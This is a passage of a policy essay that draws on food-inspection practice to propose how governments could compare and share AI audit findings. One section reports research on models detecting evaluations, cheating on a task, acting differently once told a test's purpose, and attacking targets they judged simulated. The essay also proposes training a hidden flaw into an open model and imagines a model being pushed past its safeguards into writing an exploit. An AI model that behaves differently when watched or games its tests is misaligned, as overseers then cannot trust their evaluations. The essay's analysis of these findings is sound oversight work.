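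The states could also agree in advance on how to treat results near the threshold. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that passes or fails a sample to have a decision rule that accounts for uncertainty. The states might treat a model as below the threshold only if the whole 95 percent interval is below 50 percent. The interval around 44 percent runs from about 37 to 51, and the one around 52 percent runs from about 45 to 59, so the extra duties would apply in both states.

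This rule is hard on developers whose evaluators run small tests, but developers could arrange larger ones. If the evaluator used 800 tasks and again found 44 percent, the interval would shrink to about 41 to 47 percent, and the model would be clear of the threshold.

### Saying how much an audit can rule out

Most of an AI audit produces judgments rather than percentages. One auditor may conclude that a company's security is adequate, and another may conclude the same about a rival after looking much less closely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence such a conclusion deserves.

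At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The proposal makes this a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

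These labels would help a state that receives an audit from elsewhere. If Illinois received a clean AAL-1 report and a clean AAL-2 report, it would know that the first relied more on the company's word. But the levels don't measure an auditor's skill, and two AAL-2 auditors could still report 52 and 44 percent.

This proposal also conflicts somewhat with how food laboratories work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose the methods, metrics and criteria themselves, rather than use the ones a company prefers, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for the test. But food laboratories get comparable results largely by giving up that freedom. A reasonable compromise would be for every auditor to run a fixed set of tests in the same way, then add any others they think worth trying. Regulators would compare auditors only on the fixed set.

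The proposal also recommends accrediting auditors in several tiers, with endorsements for specialties, much as a laboratory's accreditation covers only listed tests. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of the quality of audits. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

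An oversight body of this kind would be well suited to organize proficiency tests. Accreditation assessors can check whether an auditor has good procedures, but the Singaporean institute had good procedures in 2024 and its first math score was still 6 points too low, a problem that only a comparison on identical questions revealed.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike ground beef, an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can make results hard to compare because a model may recognize one test of a skill more easily than another.

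UK AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that its tests of unreleased models show that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

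A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's own finding that, in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the same model's internal signals connected a suspicion of testing to a concrete choice. The 96 and the 43 come from different tests and definitions, so they don't conflict, but they can't be compared. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an evaluator can't correct for the effect.

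Experiments that change what the model knows about the test are more informative. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the models were behaving well only because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

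A smaller experiment fits Hsu and Arnesen's result quite well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57 to 53 percent. The result fits Hsu and Arnesen's because the line revealed what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

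If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for comparing audits. One evaluator might include a sentence like that out of candor while another leaves it out. They would then report cheating rates 27 points apart for the same model on the same task, though neither had made a mistake in the usual sense. Evaluators should therefore publish exactly what they told the model. They could also run part of each test with and without a statement of its purpose and report both numbers.

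Evaluators also need a common rule for grading bad behavior when the model reasons that the test isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of a hacking incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. An evaluator who threw out those runs as unrealistic would rate the model much safer than one who counted them.

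### Shared tests that stay secret

Using the same public test in every jurisdiction would make both of the main problems worse, even though it would be the simplest way to get comparable results. A public test tends to end up in the training data of later models, so a model may score well because it has seen the answers. A model that has read about a test may also recognize it and work out its purpose, and in the OpenAI experiment, knowing the purpose was what changed behavior. The jurisdictions' results would also all be wrong in the same direction, so ten matching reports would look like strong confirmation even though they all repeated the same error.

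Proficiency tests for food laboratories keep the method the same but use a fresh sample each round, and the organizer reveals the assigned value only after the laboratories have reported. An organizer could test AI evaluators in the same way, giving them all the same new tasks each round from a large private pool. It could then retire those tasks, except for a few carried over to show whether the next set was harder. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute similarly argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as biological or cyber datasets, partly to keep it out of training data. Keeping the task pool private across several governments would be difficult.

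The organizer would also need a model with a known flaw, the equivalent of beef with a measured dose of contaminant. It could take an older open model and train a hidden flaw into it, such as a willingness to write malicious code when a request is phrased a particular way. Every evaluator would get the same copy, computing budget and deadline. Using an old, open model would mean that no developer had to risk its secrets. After several rounds, the organizer would know how much competent evaluators' results usually differ, a figure that AI evaluation now lacks.

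The scoring would have to treat unusually high results differently from the food version. A laboratory that finds far more contaminant than all the others has probably made an error, but an evaluator who gets far more out of a model than the others may simply be the best evaluator, since the model can't succeed at tasks that are beyond it. The organizer should first check a very high score for lenient grading and leaked answers. If the score holds up, the evaluators closer to the average need retraining.

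## Sharing findings that contain secrets

Two authorities can compare findings only if the law lets them share those findings. Food inspection reports often contain information a company may keep from its rivals, such as its recipes, suppliers and customers. By default, the FDA treats a state official like any other member of the public, and a record it releases to one person must generally go to anyone else who asks. It therefore needs a legal way to give a record to a state inspector without making it public.

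### How a state gets to see the file

The FDA shares confidential commercial information with state and local agencies mainly under a regulation called 21 CFR 20.88. According to the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the receiving agency must show in writing that it has legal authority to keep the information from the public, and commit in writing not to pass it on without permission. An FDA official must also find a reason to share, usually that sharing would serve public health because the state has relevant information or can act faster than the FDA.

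Trade secrets get more protection than confidential commercial information, which a 20.88 agreement covers. FDA's *Information Sharing* gives customer lists, supplier lists and records that trace a food to its source as examples of such information. A trade secret is more closely tied to how a company makes its product, like the formula for a soft drink's flavoring. The FDA can't share a trade secret under an agreement unless the owner consents. The full regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, has one other exception, which lets a state scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review read the material there while the FDA keeps physical control of it.

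A state official can also become a commissioned official, who has roughly the same access to FDA records as a temporary federal employee. Candidates for field work commissions undergo credit, criminal and reference checks. Commissioned officials may see trade secrets, and FDA's *Confidentiality* warns that an unauthorized disclosure may be a federal crime. *Information Sharing Between FDA & State Agencies* (Cates, 2015) reports 4,074 commissioned officials and 84 agreements under 20.88 in June 2015. Contract inspections are the third route.

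FDA's *Non-Public Information Sharing w/States Matrix* sets out who may see what:

| Route | Who signs | Trade secrets? | Who in the state may see the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term food agreement | Agency head, for all staff | No | Staff the agreement covers |
| Case-specific agreement | Each official | No | Officials who signed |
| Commissioning | Each official | Yes | Commissioned officials in the same commodity area |
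| Contract inspection | State agency | Yes | Colleagues who need it for the work |

The long-term agreement was an improvement. Before July 2014, every official who needed access had to sign, and a state had to request particular information before the FDA would offer an agreement to cover it. Now one signature covers the state agency for five years. The FDA's partnership agreements with New York and California (*MOU 225-23-001* and *MOU 225-21-018*) require each state to keep a long-term agreement in force.

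On every route, the state needs the FDA's written permission to pass the material to anyone else. The FDA even owns the records of a contract inspection that a state employee carried out under state law. Cates, who worked in the FDA's Office of Partnerships, gives the example of a health department employee who learns through an agreement that a contaminated food is in the local school lunch program. Sharing the confidential details with the education department would be a breach, and the employee or the whole health department could lose access to FDA information. The employee could email the FDA for permission, but the schools might serve the food before the FDA replied.

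### Washington State's open records

A state can promise secrecy only if its own law allows it. Washington's Public Records Act had fewer exemptions than the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so someone might have obtained from the state a record the FDA would have withheld. In 2018 the FDA stopped giving non-public information to the state's agriculture department.

The department dropped out of national conference calls on outbreaks and recalls because confidential information might come up. It also stood to lose FDA contracts worth about $5 million a year, which paid for about 20 of its 60 food and feed safety positions, according to Food Safety News' *Exemptions added to state public disclosure act to get FDA to resume* (2019). The legislature unanimously passed a fix, which took effect in July 2019.

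The Washington State Legislature's *Federal food and drug administration information* (2019) fixes this by protecting FDA records to the extent that FOIA would. This is a sensible way to write such an exemption, because a record that anyone could get from the FDA stays open in Washington too. But the exemption mentions only records obtained under a contract or a commissioning agreement, so a record obtained solely under a 20.88 agreement may need another exemption.

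### From state databases to the FDA

States face fewer legal obstacles when they send information to the FDA, and the obstacles are mostly practical. The FDA can protect a state's investigation records as if its own staff had written them, and for longer if the state insists.

Contract inspections reach the FDA through eSAF, but most states keep the results of their other inspections in their own databases. When the FDA gets those results, it has to match each plant to its own list of food firms, where the same plant may appear under another name or an old address. The New York and California agreements therefore have the state and the FDA compare and reconcile their lists regularly. In both agreements, the FDA promised only to explore whether a state's inspections count toward the FDA's inspection targets.

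Federal regulators use some state findings. FDA's *Domestic Mutual Reliance Work by Division* describes a pilot in which New York's laboratory results on imported food support federal action. Maine has paused its contract inspections but still exchanges information about outbreaks.

The BRIDGE project is supposed to make such exchanges normal nationwide by the end of 2030. Its current trials cover data sharing and joint planning, and its goals include digital systems that work together and a shared view of which plants are riskiest. The FDA's description of the project doesn't name a data system or a common format, and it doesn't mention changing the confidentiality rules. The omission of the confidentiality rules may matter more. New software could deliver a state's findings to the FDA much faster, but the FDA still couldn't lawfully show a state a record that the disclosure rules keep from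 it.

### Blacked-out reports and missing store lists

Steven Mandernach, who leads the food and drug officials' association AFDO, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 how the rules work in practice (*Leader of food and drug officials' group says FDA needs to communicate*, Food Safety News, 2026). In one of his examples, the FDA asked a state to follow up a complaint about a grocery store and sent a document with everything blacked out except the store's name and location. In another, it asked a state to take action against a facility but redacted the violations, which left the state with no evidence to act on. Mandernach said states may have to file FOIA requests, as a journalist would, for routine inspection reports that the FDA used to share more directly. He also said federal and state inspectors sometimes duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

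AFDO represents the agencies that want the information, so this is one side's account. But it fits the FDA's own guidance. Under the agency's matrix, staff should, wherever possible, redact non-public information that a state doesn't need, even if they could legally share it. They therefore have to guess what a state inspector will need, and they can easily guess wrong.

During the lead-contaminated applesauce case of 2023 and 2024, information moved well from a state to the FDA but poorly from the FDA to the states. North Carolina officials found high lead levels in young children, traced them to cinnamon applesauce pouches and sent their laboratory results to the FDA, which led to a recall. States then had to check that stores had removed the pouches, but they had only limited information about where the product had gone. Some investigated for themselves and called one another. *Representatives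 Ross, Rulli Introduce Legislation to Improve Food Safety Through Information Sharing* (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, 2026) cites the recall as a success for communication between governments, which is fair for the events leading up to the recall.

In late 2025, California officials noticed a rise in infant botulism, and investigators traced it to ByHeart formula. There were 48 confirmed and probable cases in 17 states. State agencies told AFDO that they made 1,986 recall checks in the first week, while the FDA reported 21. By the end of the third week, the states had made 4,459 checks and found the formula still on sale at 7 percent of the stores they visited. If each check was at a different store, they found it on sale at about 310 stores.

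The FDA shared the full list of stores only with states that had a 20.88 agreement. Many states had one, but few of the nearly 2,200 local agencies did. The FDA suggested that states without an agreement visit major retailers and report what they found. Nobody has shown how many of those 310 stores inspectors would have reached sooner with the list, though they would at least have known where to start.

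### Why the FDA holds back

The FDA has good reasons for caution. FOIA's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to FDA training slides, it protects the owner's financial interests and prevents competitive harm. For example, a rival could use a company's customer list to solicit its customers. FDA employees can also face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets, so an employee who is unsure has a strong incentive to redact.

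The FDA names customer lists as something it can share under a 20.88 agreement. Ross's office says the FDA has no authority to share this kind of information because it counts as proprietary, which seems too strong. In the formula recall, the problem was that most local agencies hadn't signed an agreement beforehand, and agreements take time to negotiate. The USDA has a separate rule for giving states the distribution lists from recalls, but according to FindLaw it requires the same two promises.

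The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal and State Food Safety Information Sharing Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Ross and Representative Michael Rulli introduced in April, would remove that step. The FDA could give state and local health authorities unredacted inspection results, complaints, laboratory results and distribution lists without a prior agreement. The recipients could pass the material on if they decided it was necessary to contain an outbreak, carry out a recall or enforce state law. The health department in Cates's example could then warn the schools. AFDO (2026) supports the bill. Because the bill would permit sharing but not require it, an overcautious FDA employee could still refuse.

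### Four kinds of AI secret

The FDA's rules mainly protect companies from their competitors. An AI audit or model evaluation can also contain material that endangers other people or spoils later tests.

| Material | Example | Main harm from a leak | Whose consent matters | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods | Rivals copy the developer | Developer | When the method is public or outdated |
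| Security details | A gap in the protection of the model's weights | Thieves get in | Developer | Some time after the repair |
| Hazardous findings | Steps toward a pathogen; an attack on unpatched software | Strangers get hurt | Developer's alone isn't enough | After patching for software; perhaps never for biology |
| Test questions | A private set of hacking tasks | Later scores mean less | Evaluator | When the evaluator retires them |

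The FDA can share a trade secret if its owner agrees, and that rule would work for a developer's training methods. It would be a bad rule for a virus recipe, because a leak would mostly harm people other than the developer. Test questions need to be kept from the developer most of all. An agreement that put all three in one "confidential" category would either protect the virus recipe too little or restrict sharing of the rest too much.

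### Who could tell whom today

California has the clearest authority to share information. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general send reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It also exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. It isn't clear whether "state agencies" includes those of other states, and the law doesn't mention foreign governments. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, which regulators in Illinois and the EU could read.

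Illinois can do less, because it normally receives only a redacted audit report. It can't share the missing parts with California or use them as evidence, though it also can't leak them. This problem resembles the redacted violations in Mandernach's example. If Illinois obtained an unredacted report, it could probably make the first of the FDA's two promises because of the act's public-records exemption.

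Federal testers can share the results of classified tests only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. Some state emergency officials have clearances, but a clearance alone doesn't entitle them to a particular file. One of the two criminal laws the FDA cites also applies to federal employees generally, so a tester who revealed a developer's trade secrets without legal authority would risk prosecution. As of September, the government hadn't published its testing framework, so states couldn't tell whether it contained anything like 20.88.

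The EU AI Office has a more promising route under Article 78 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The US federal government could sign one. Whether Illinois could sign one on its own is a legal question in both the US and the EU.

For trade secrets and security details, the developer's consent is the easiest way around most of these limits. A developer might welcome sharing if it meant answering the same questions once instead of four times. But developers would be least willing to consent after a bad result, so authorities should ask before an audit begins. Evaluators can usually share their own test questions without anyone else's permission, unless a contract or classification prevents it.

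The type of incident determines which authority hears of it first. Illinois and New York usually have earlier deadlines than California, which gives developers 15 days to report. But if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires a report within 24 hours, which the developer may make to a police department rather than the state's AI officials. Signatories of the EU code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

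The European Union may be the only authority told about a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that California, like Illinois, defines a reportable theft by its consequences, and its law requires death or injury. If a test finds dangerous abilities and the developer has volunteered for federal testing, federal officials may know weeks before the release, while a state may learn of them from a published summary.

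### A tiered agreement

Authorities could sign one agreement in advance, with a single signature for each agency, and sort material into three tiers:

1. **Notice.** Every member learns within 24 hours which model is involved, what kind of risk it poses, how serious it is and whether there is a fix. The notice contains none of the four kinds of secret.
2. **Working file.** Named officials get what they need to protect people or enforce the law, including relevant trade secrets and security details. Their agency must first make the FDA's two promises.
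3. **Reading room.** Attack code, biological methods and unused test questions stay with whoever holds them. A few approved experts may read them there, as a visiting scientist does at the FDA.

Further rules would address the failures in food inspection. An authority that asks another to act would have to hand over the evidence for acting. A member could get back any information it had supplied. Recipients of the working file could warn people in danger without asking permission, if they revealed only what the warning required. Anyone who redacts something would have to give a reason and a date for reviewing the redaction.

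Developers could fairly object that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of 12 agencies has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. With three agencies it is about 6 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the third tier should be very small. The objection is much weaker for the first tier, where a leak would reveal little.

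### One serious finding

Suppose a European evaluator is testing a model from Tamarack, the invented developer, in May 2029. The evaluator gets around the model's safeguards, and the model writes a working attack on a patient-records program. About 40 hospitals in Illinois use the program, and its maker has no patch yet. Nobody has used the attack.

Under current law, Tamarack sends the evaluator's report to the AI Office. It probably owes Illinois and California no incident report, because nobody has been hurt. It might tell federal agencies, but it doesn't have to. Illinois could read about the problem in a redacted audit report the following year. Meanwhile, officials in Peoria would not know about a danger to their hospitals that the AI Office already knew about.

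Under the tiered agreement, Illinois gets a notice within a day that describes a severe risk to health care software without naming the program. The state's emergency agency then asks hospitals to check their backups. Officials with access to the working file learn the program's name and version, identify the 40 hospitals and warn them. By then so many people know the name that it could easily leak within days, so the working file leaves out the attack code and the prompts that produced it. The program's maker and Tamarack get the code because they have to fix the problem. An expert from California reads the test logs in a secure room to check that the danger is as serious as described in the notice. The evaluator gives Tamarack the one task that exposed the weakness, stops using that task in tests and keeps its other tasks private.

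The agreement would work less well if federal testers had found the attack first and classified it, because the agreement couldn't override classification. The testers would have to write an unclassified notice at the same time as the classified report. Intelligence agencies already do something similar when they attach a less secret summary that they can share separately.

A biological finding would be harder still to share. Hospitals can check their backups, but they could do little with the news that a model can help someone make a particular pathogen, and that news might give somebody the idea. For such a finding, the notice should say only that the safeguards failed and whether Tamarack has repaired them, and the working file should add very little. Only the developer, the testers who check the repair, and perhaps a few public health laboratories could use the details.

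## When some jurisdictions have fewer staff and less money

Illinois could receive every warning that other authorities send and still have no one on staff who can evaluate them. State food agencies have similarly uneven capacity. In Agri-Pulse's *Shifting FDA food safety inspection to states has big challenges*, Brian Ronholm, a former USDA official now at Consumer Reports, calls some state inspection programs very strong and others "pretty much a skeleton program". Federal agencies have to work with both, because contaminated food can come from either kind of state.

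### Paying for weaker programs

The USDA pays up to half the cost of ordinary state meat inspection, so a $4 million program needs at least $2 million of the state's own money. This helps states that are willing and able to pay their share, but a state that can't raise the $2 million gets nothing. Funding was a concern even in West Virginia, which had taken part for 54 years when USDA quoted its agriculture commissioner as saying that funding must be a priority to keep the even split. The department committed $14.5 million to state meat programs in fiscal year 2025, and Congress provided another $15.2 million for 2026, according to USDA.

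The FDA pays the whole cost of most state programs that inspect fruit and vegetable farms. State inspectors made 10,406 produce inspections between spring 2019 and June 2024, while the FDA made 608, according to AFDO's *Produce Safety* (2024). Full funding lets a poor state take part, but it also makes inspectors' jobs directly vulnerable to federal cuts. AFDO warned that a proposed cut from $27 million to $19 million would leave two in five state produce safety positions without funding.

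Something similar then happened across the state food programs, which had come to rely on about $117 million a year from the FDA. Of that, $34 million was carried over from earlier years, and the FDA warned the states that the carried-over money was running out. States prepared for cuts of 40 to 60 percent in their cooperative agreements. Some laid off inspectors or moved them into other jobs, and would have to train new ones when the money came back, according to Agri-Pulse's *FDA continuing talks about shifting food inspection to states*. The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) reported that state food laboratories also cut scientists or froze hiring.

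Congress has since reserved at least $116 million for state and local food inspection in fiscal year 2026, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. That roughly restores the old level. NASDA says fully supporting the existing programs would take about $170 million, so by its estimate the states are about a third short even without new work. NASDA has a reason to estimate high because it is asking for the money, but the layoffs suggest that the shortage is real.

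### Letting a state do less

A small state can take part without inspecting everything. The FDA's contracts make specialties such as seafood and low-acid canned food optional, so a state with three generalists can inspect bakeries and warehouses and leave the canneries to the FDA. A state that loses a qualified auditor and can't find another stays in the program but goes back to sharing the inspector audits with FDA staff.

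This only works if the FDA has specialists to do the inspections that states leave out. Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA announced internally that its specialized field inspectors would become generalists on October 1, 2026. That may make scheduling easier, but over time it could leave the FDA less able to inspect the difficult plants that states with fewer resources decline.

A state can also give up meat inspection altogether. FSIS then designates the state for federal inspection, publishes a notice in the Federal Register, and takes over inspection of the plants that sell only within the state. The approval of Nevada's program brought the number of states with their own programs to 30. Plants in the other 20 rely on federal inspectors. Consumers are fairly well protected when a state drops out, since federal inspectors replace the state's. But the federal government then pays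 most of the cost instead of up to half, which gives it a good reason to keep struggling state programs going.

No equivalent takeover exists for other food. If a state drops its FDA contract, its plants stay on the FDA's list and the agency has to find its own inspectors, which it often doesn't have.

### When the federal agency falls behind

In fiscal year 2019, the FDA missed the deadline for about 7 percent of the high-risk domestic facilities due for inspection. GAO found that the share rose to 40 percent in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021. For other facilities, the share rose from about 38 percent to nearly 74 percent between 2020 and 2021. FDA officials blamed the 35-day government shutdown in fiscal year 2019 and then the pandemic. These largely explain the jump, but not why inspections were still well below their earlier level in 2023.

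These percentages overstate the FDA's performance because they count attempted visits to closed plants. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) found that from fiscal year 2017 through 2023, investigators tried to visit more than 8,700 facilities that were seasonal or temporarily closed, and that 88 percent of those got no physical inspection later in that period.

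The inspector general estimated that the FDA needs about 7,000 inspections of high-risk facilities a year to meet its deadlines. The FDA averaged 4,326 a year in 2022 and 2023, which the inspector general put at about 58 percent of the target. (The percentage presumably uses an unrounded target, since 4,326 is 62 percent of 7,000.) The shortfall also depends on how many facilities are high-risk. The inspector general counted about 22,000, and GAO just over 17,000. With GAO's count, the FDA would need about 5,700 inspections a year and would have done roughly three-quarters of them.

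The FDA and the states share the shortfall, because these counts include inspections that states do under FDA contract. But the counts leave out most of the states' other visits, so some plants that look overdue in FDA records have probably had a visit from a state inspector quite recently.

The FDA and the states together once had enough capacity. They inspected 6,942 high-risk facilities in 2017, close to the number the law now requires. By 2023, federal spending on domestic food inspections had fallen 6 percent after inflation, while the number of facilities had grown by more than 5,000.

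Follow-up visits were even later. After 91 percent of inspections that found significant violations, the FDA did not return within six months. The agency disputes this figure because its own count excludes time spent on enforcement before a return visit. The inspector general counted from the end of the original inspection, which seems better because a plant can keep making unsafe food while the FDA prepares a letter. The FDA agreed with all four of the report's recommendations, but the inspector general still lists them all as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

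### Vacancies that take years to fill

In July 2024 the FDA had filled 90 percent of its food investigator positions, and nearly a quarter of its 432 food investigators were already eligible to retire. In May 2025 the agency told the inspector general that nearly 90 positions were vacant. A month later, officials put the vacancy rate at close to 20 percent, and at about 40 percent in the team that inspects infant formula and other critical foods, according to CBS News' *FDA food inspector vacancies near 20% after Trump hiring freeze*. A department spokesperson told CBS that the FDA "continues to meet its inspection obligations". That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own letter to the inspector general, which said meeting them had been challenging.

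Staffing had improved only a little by September 2026, when Perrone (2026), in *The agency just can’t achieve what is required*, reported a workforce of more than 420, with 10 to 15 percent of positions chronically unfilled. The number of inspectors also doesn't reflect losses among their support staff. The FDA had eliminated more than half of the staff who book travel, so inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and hotels.

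FDA officials estimate that it takes about two years to fully train a new investigator. A Rutgers food scientist quoted in FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’* (2026) says it takes two or three. Someone hired in January 2027 would be fully trained in 2029 or 2030, close to the end of the FDA's planned handover of routine inspections to the states.

### Handing routine inspections to the states

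The handover began with a leaked budget document in April 2025. It proposed that states carry out all routine food inspections, but the health department denied having any such plan, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Rumored FDA Budget Proposal Would Cut Funding, Move Routine Food Inspections*. Later that year, the FDA was working on a five-year transition, which became the BRIDGE project.

There is a good case for relying more on state inspectors. They travel shorter distances, so they can visit more often and at lower cost. FDA staff would have more time for foreign plants, which they need because foreign food inspections fell 17 percent in fiscal year 2025, to 1,140. States already make nearly all produce inspections, and in the Grade A milk program they inspect the dairies while the FDA trains the state staff and audits their work. Roberta Wagner of the International Dairy Foods Association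 has suggested using the milk program as the model.

But Wagner doubts that the change would save money if the states did it properly. She also worries that a company with plants in several states could face very different inspections. Ronholm is concerned about states with a large food industry and a minimal inspection program. He wants strong federal oversight of the states, but the FDA's staff cuts could undermine that oversight. Supporters also see state inspectors' closer relationships with companies as an advantage, but an inspector who knows the plant manager well may find it harder to write up a violation.

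The trials may not answer these questions. AFDO's Mandernach expected the FDA to choose states that already do more of the inspections than it does. Success in those states would provide little evidence of how a thinly staffed program would perform, so the FDA should include at least one state with a weak program before it expands the project. Mandernach told Congress in April 2026 that BRIDGE would be hard to carry out fairly unless money came with the responsibility, Food Safety News reported.

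In late 2026 the transfer is still at the testing stage. *FDA to hand off food inspections to states* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that Donald Prater, the FDA's deputy commissioner for food, promoted it in July as one of the agency's "most ambitious projects". In the budget for fiscal year 2027, the president supports the transfer and asks Congress to let the FDA share complaints and laboratory results with states, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026). On this evidence, the FDA should hand over inspections one state at a time, as each shows that it has the staff, because a single national date would be much riskier.

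### Who can test an AI model?

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The authorities that would use the audit results have very different staff levels and budgets. CAISSI, in the table below, is the US Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI, formerly called CAISI. The staff and budget figures are from 2024 and 2025 and have probably changed, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

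| Authority | Staff and money | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Voluntary; has tested unreleased models |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff across all its work; about €9 million offered for outside technical help | Can demand documents and evaluate models |
| CAISSI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under an earlier name | Voluntary |
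| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | No testing team required by the act | Incident reports and redacted audits |
| California emergency and operations agencies | No testing team required by the acts | Incident reports; auditors' methods |

The British budget was roughly eight times the American one, though the American center can also draw on staff elsewhere in government. The UK has the most testers but depends on developers' cooperation, while the EU can require it but has to buy some of its expertise from outside. Illinois will receive the first mandatory audits in the United States, but its law doesn't require the state to employ anyone who could repeat one.

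Nobody keeps a count of qualified private evaluators, and California's registration rule doesn't take effect until 2029, but a reasonable guess is a few hundred worldwide. Perhaps 10 to 20 organizations outside the developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, do serious testing of frontier models. If each has 10 to 30 people who can run such tests, the total is between 100 and 600. Far fewer could lead a test for biological weapons, and some can't audit a particular developer because they have worked for it.

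A few hundred testers may be enough if governments share the results. Suppose eight developers each release four important models a year, and each model needs tests in five areas of risk. If testing each area takes three person-months, the total is 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full time. If four governments each commissioned all of these tests separately, they would need 160 people, more than half of a pool of 300.

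The shortage is less severe for the audits Illinois requires, because experienced accountants and security auditors could do much of the work with help from a few AI specialists.

### Sharing specialists or hiring them

Pooling specialists would save more in AI than in food, because two states usually get the same AI model and one good test can serve both. If Ohio and Oregon pool their food inspectors, they still have to inspect a cannery in each state. A small state also has little need for a full-time expert on biological weapons, and would probably struggle to keep one.

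When every government depends on the same team, they all repeat its mistakes and lose their tests if it loses its funding. This kind of disruption has happened at the FDA, where a shutdown, a pandemic and a run of retirements left the agency years behind. It couldn't recover quickly because new inspectors take so long to train. A jurisdiction with no experts of its own would also have trouble noticing poor work by the shared team.

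Governments should therefore share the rarest specialists, and each should keep at least two people who can read an evaluation critically, in case one leaves. A large state such as California could also build its own testing team, which would give other governments a second opinion on the shared specialists' results.

Like the produce program, the shared fund should not require matching money, which would leave out the jurisdictions that most need help. It should pay the full cost of the first two people in a poor jurisdiction. To avoid the produce program's weakness, it should commit the money for at least three years, because a single bad budget could otherwise drive away people who took two years to train. The agreement should also name a replacement for the shared team in advance, because no authority has a duty to take over if a state loses its AI auditors, whereas everyone knows who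 takes over when a state gives up meat inspection.

### What Franklin can check without an evaluator

Franklin is the invented state that counts smaller disasters as catastrophic. Suppose it has two capable officials, neither of whom can test a model, and Tamarack releases a new one there. The officials could still find out a good deal:

- **Whether the tests match the release.** They can compare the version and dates in the test report with the version Tamarack put on sale.
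- **Whether Tamarack kept its promises.** If its framework lists six tests and the model report covers five, they can ask about the sixth.
- **Whether it told everyone the same thing.** They can compare its disclosures in Illinois and California with any public summary from Europe. A risk that appears in only one of them needs an explanation, though different legal definitions may supply it.
- **Who did the audit.** They can look up the auditor's other clients and read what the report says about gaps in access.
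- **Whether the risk is catastrophic in Franklin.** If the report estimates deaths and damage, they only have to compare the numbers with the state's threshold.
- **Who would get hurt locally.** They can find out which hospitals and utilities use the model and whom to call at each. Franklin can do this better than any outside evaluator.

None of this shows whether the tests were any good. The officials should borrow a specialist for a few days to look at the tests that matter most to the state, starting with the one on hospital software. If they can't get one, Franklin should record that it has checked the paperwork but not assessed the model's safety, so that no other state mistakes its review for an evaluation.

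## Accepting another country's inspections

An authority with few specialists could save a lot of work by accepting tests that another country has already done. Drug and medical device regulators have tried three ways of doing this. The United States and the European Union accept each other's drug inspections under a formal agreement. More than 50 drug authorities belong to a scheme that helps them trust one another's inspections but doesn't oblige them to accept any. Five medical device regulators share a single audit by a private body, and each draws its own legal conclusion from it.

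### Assessing drug inspectors one country at a time

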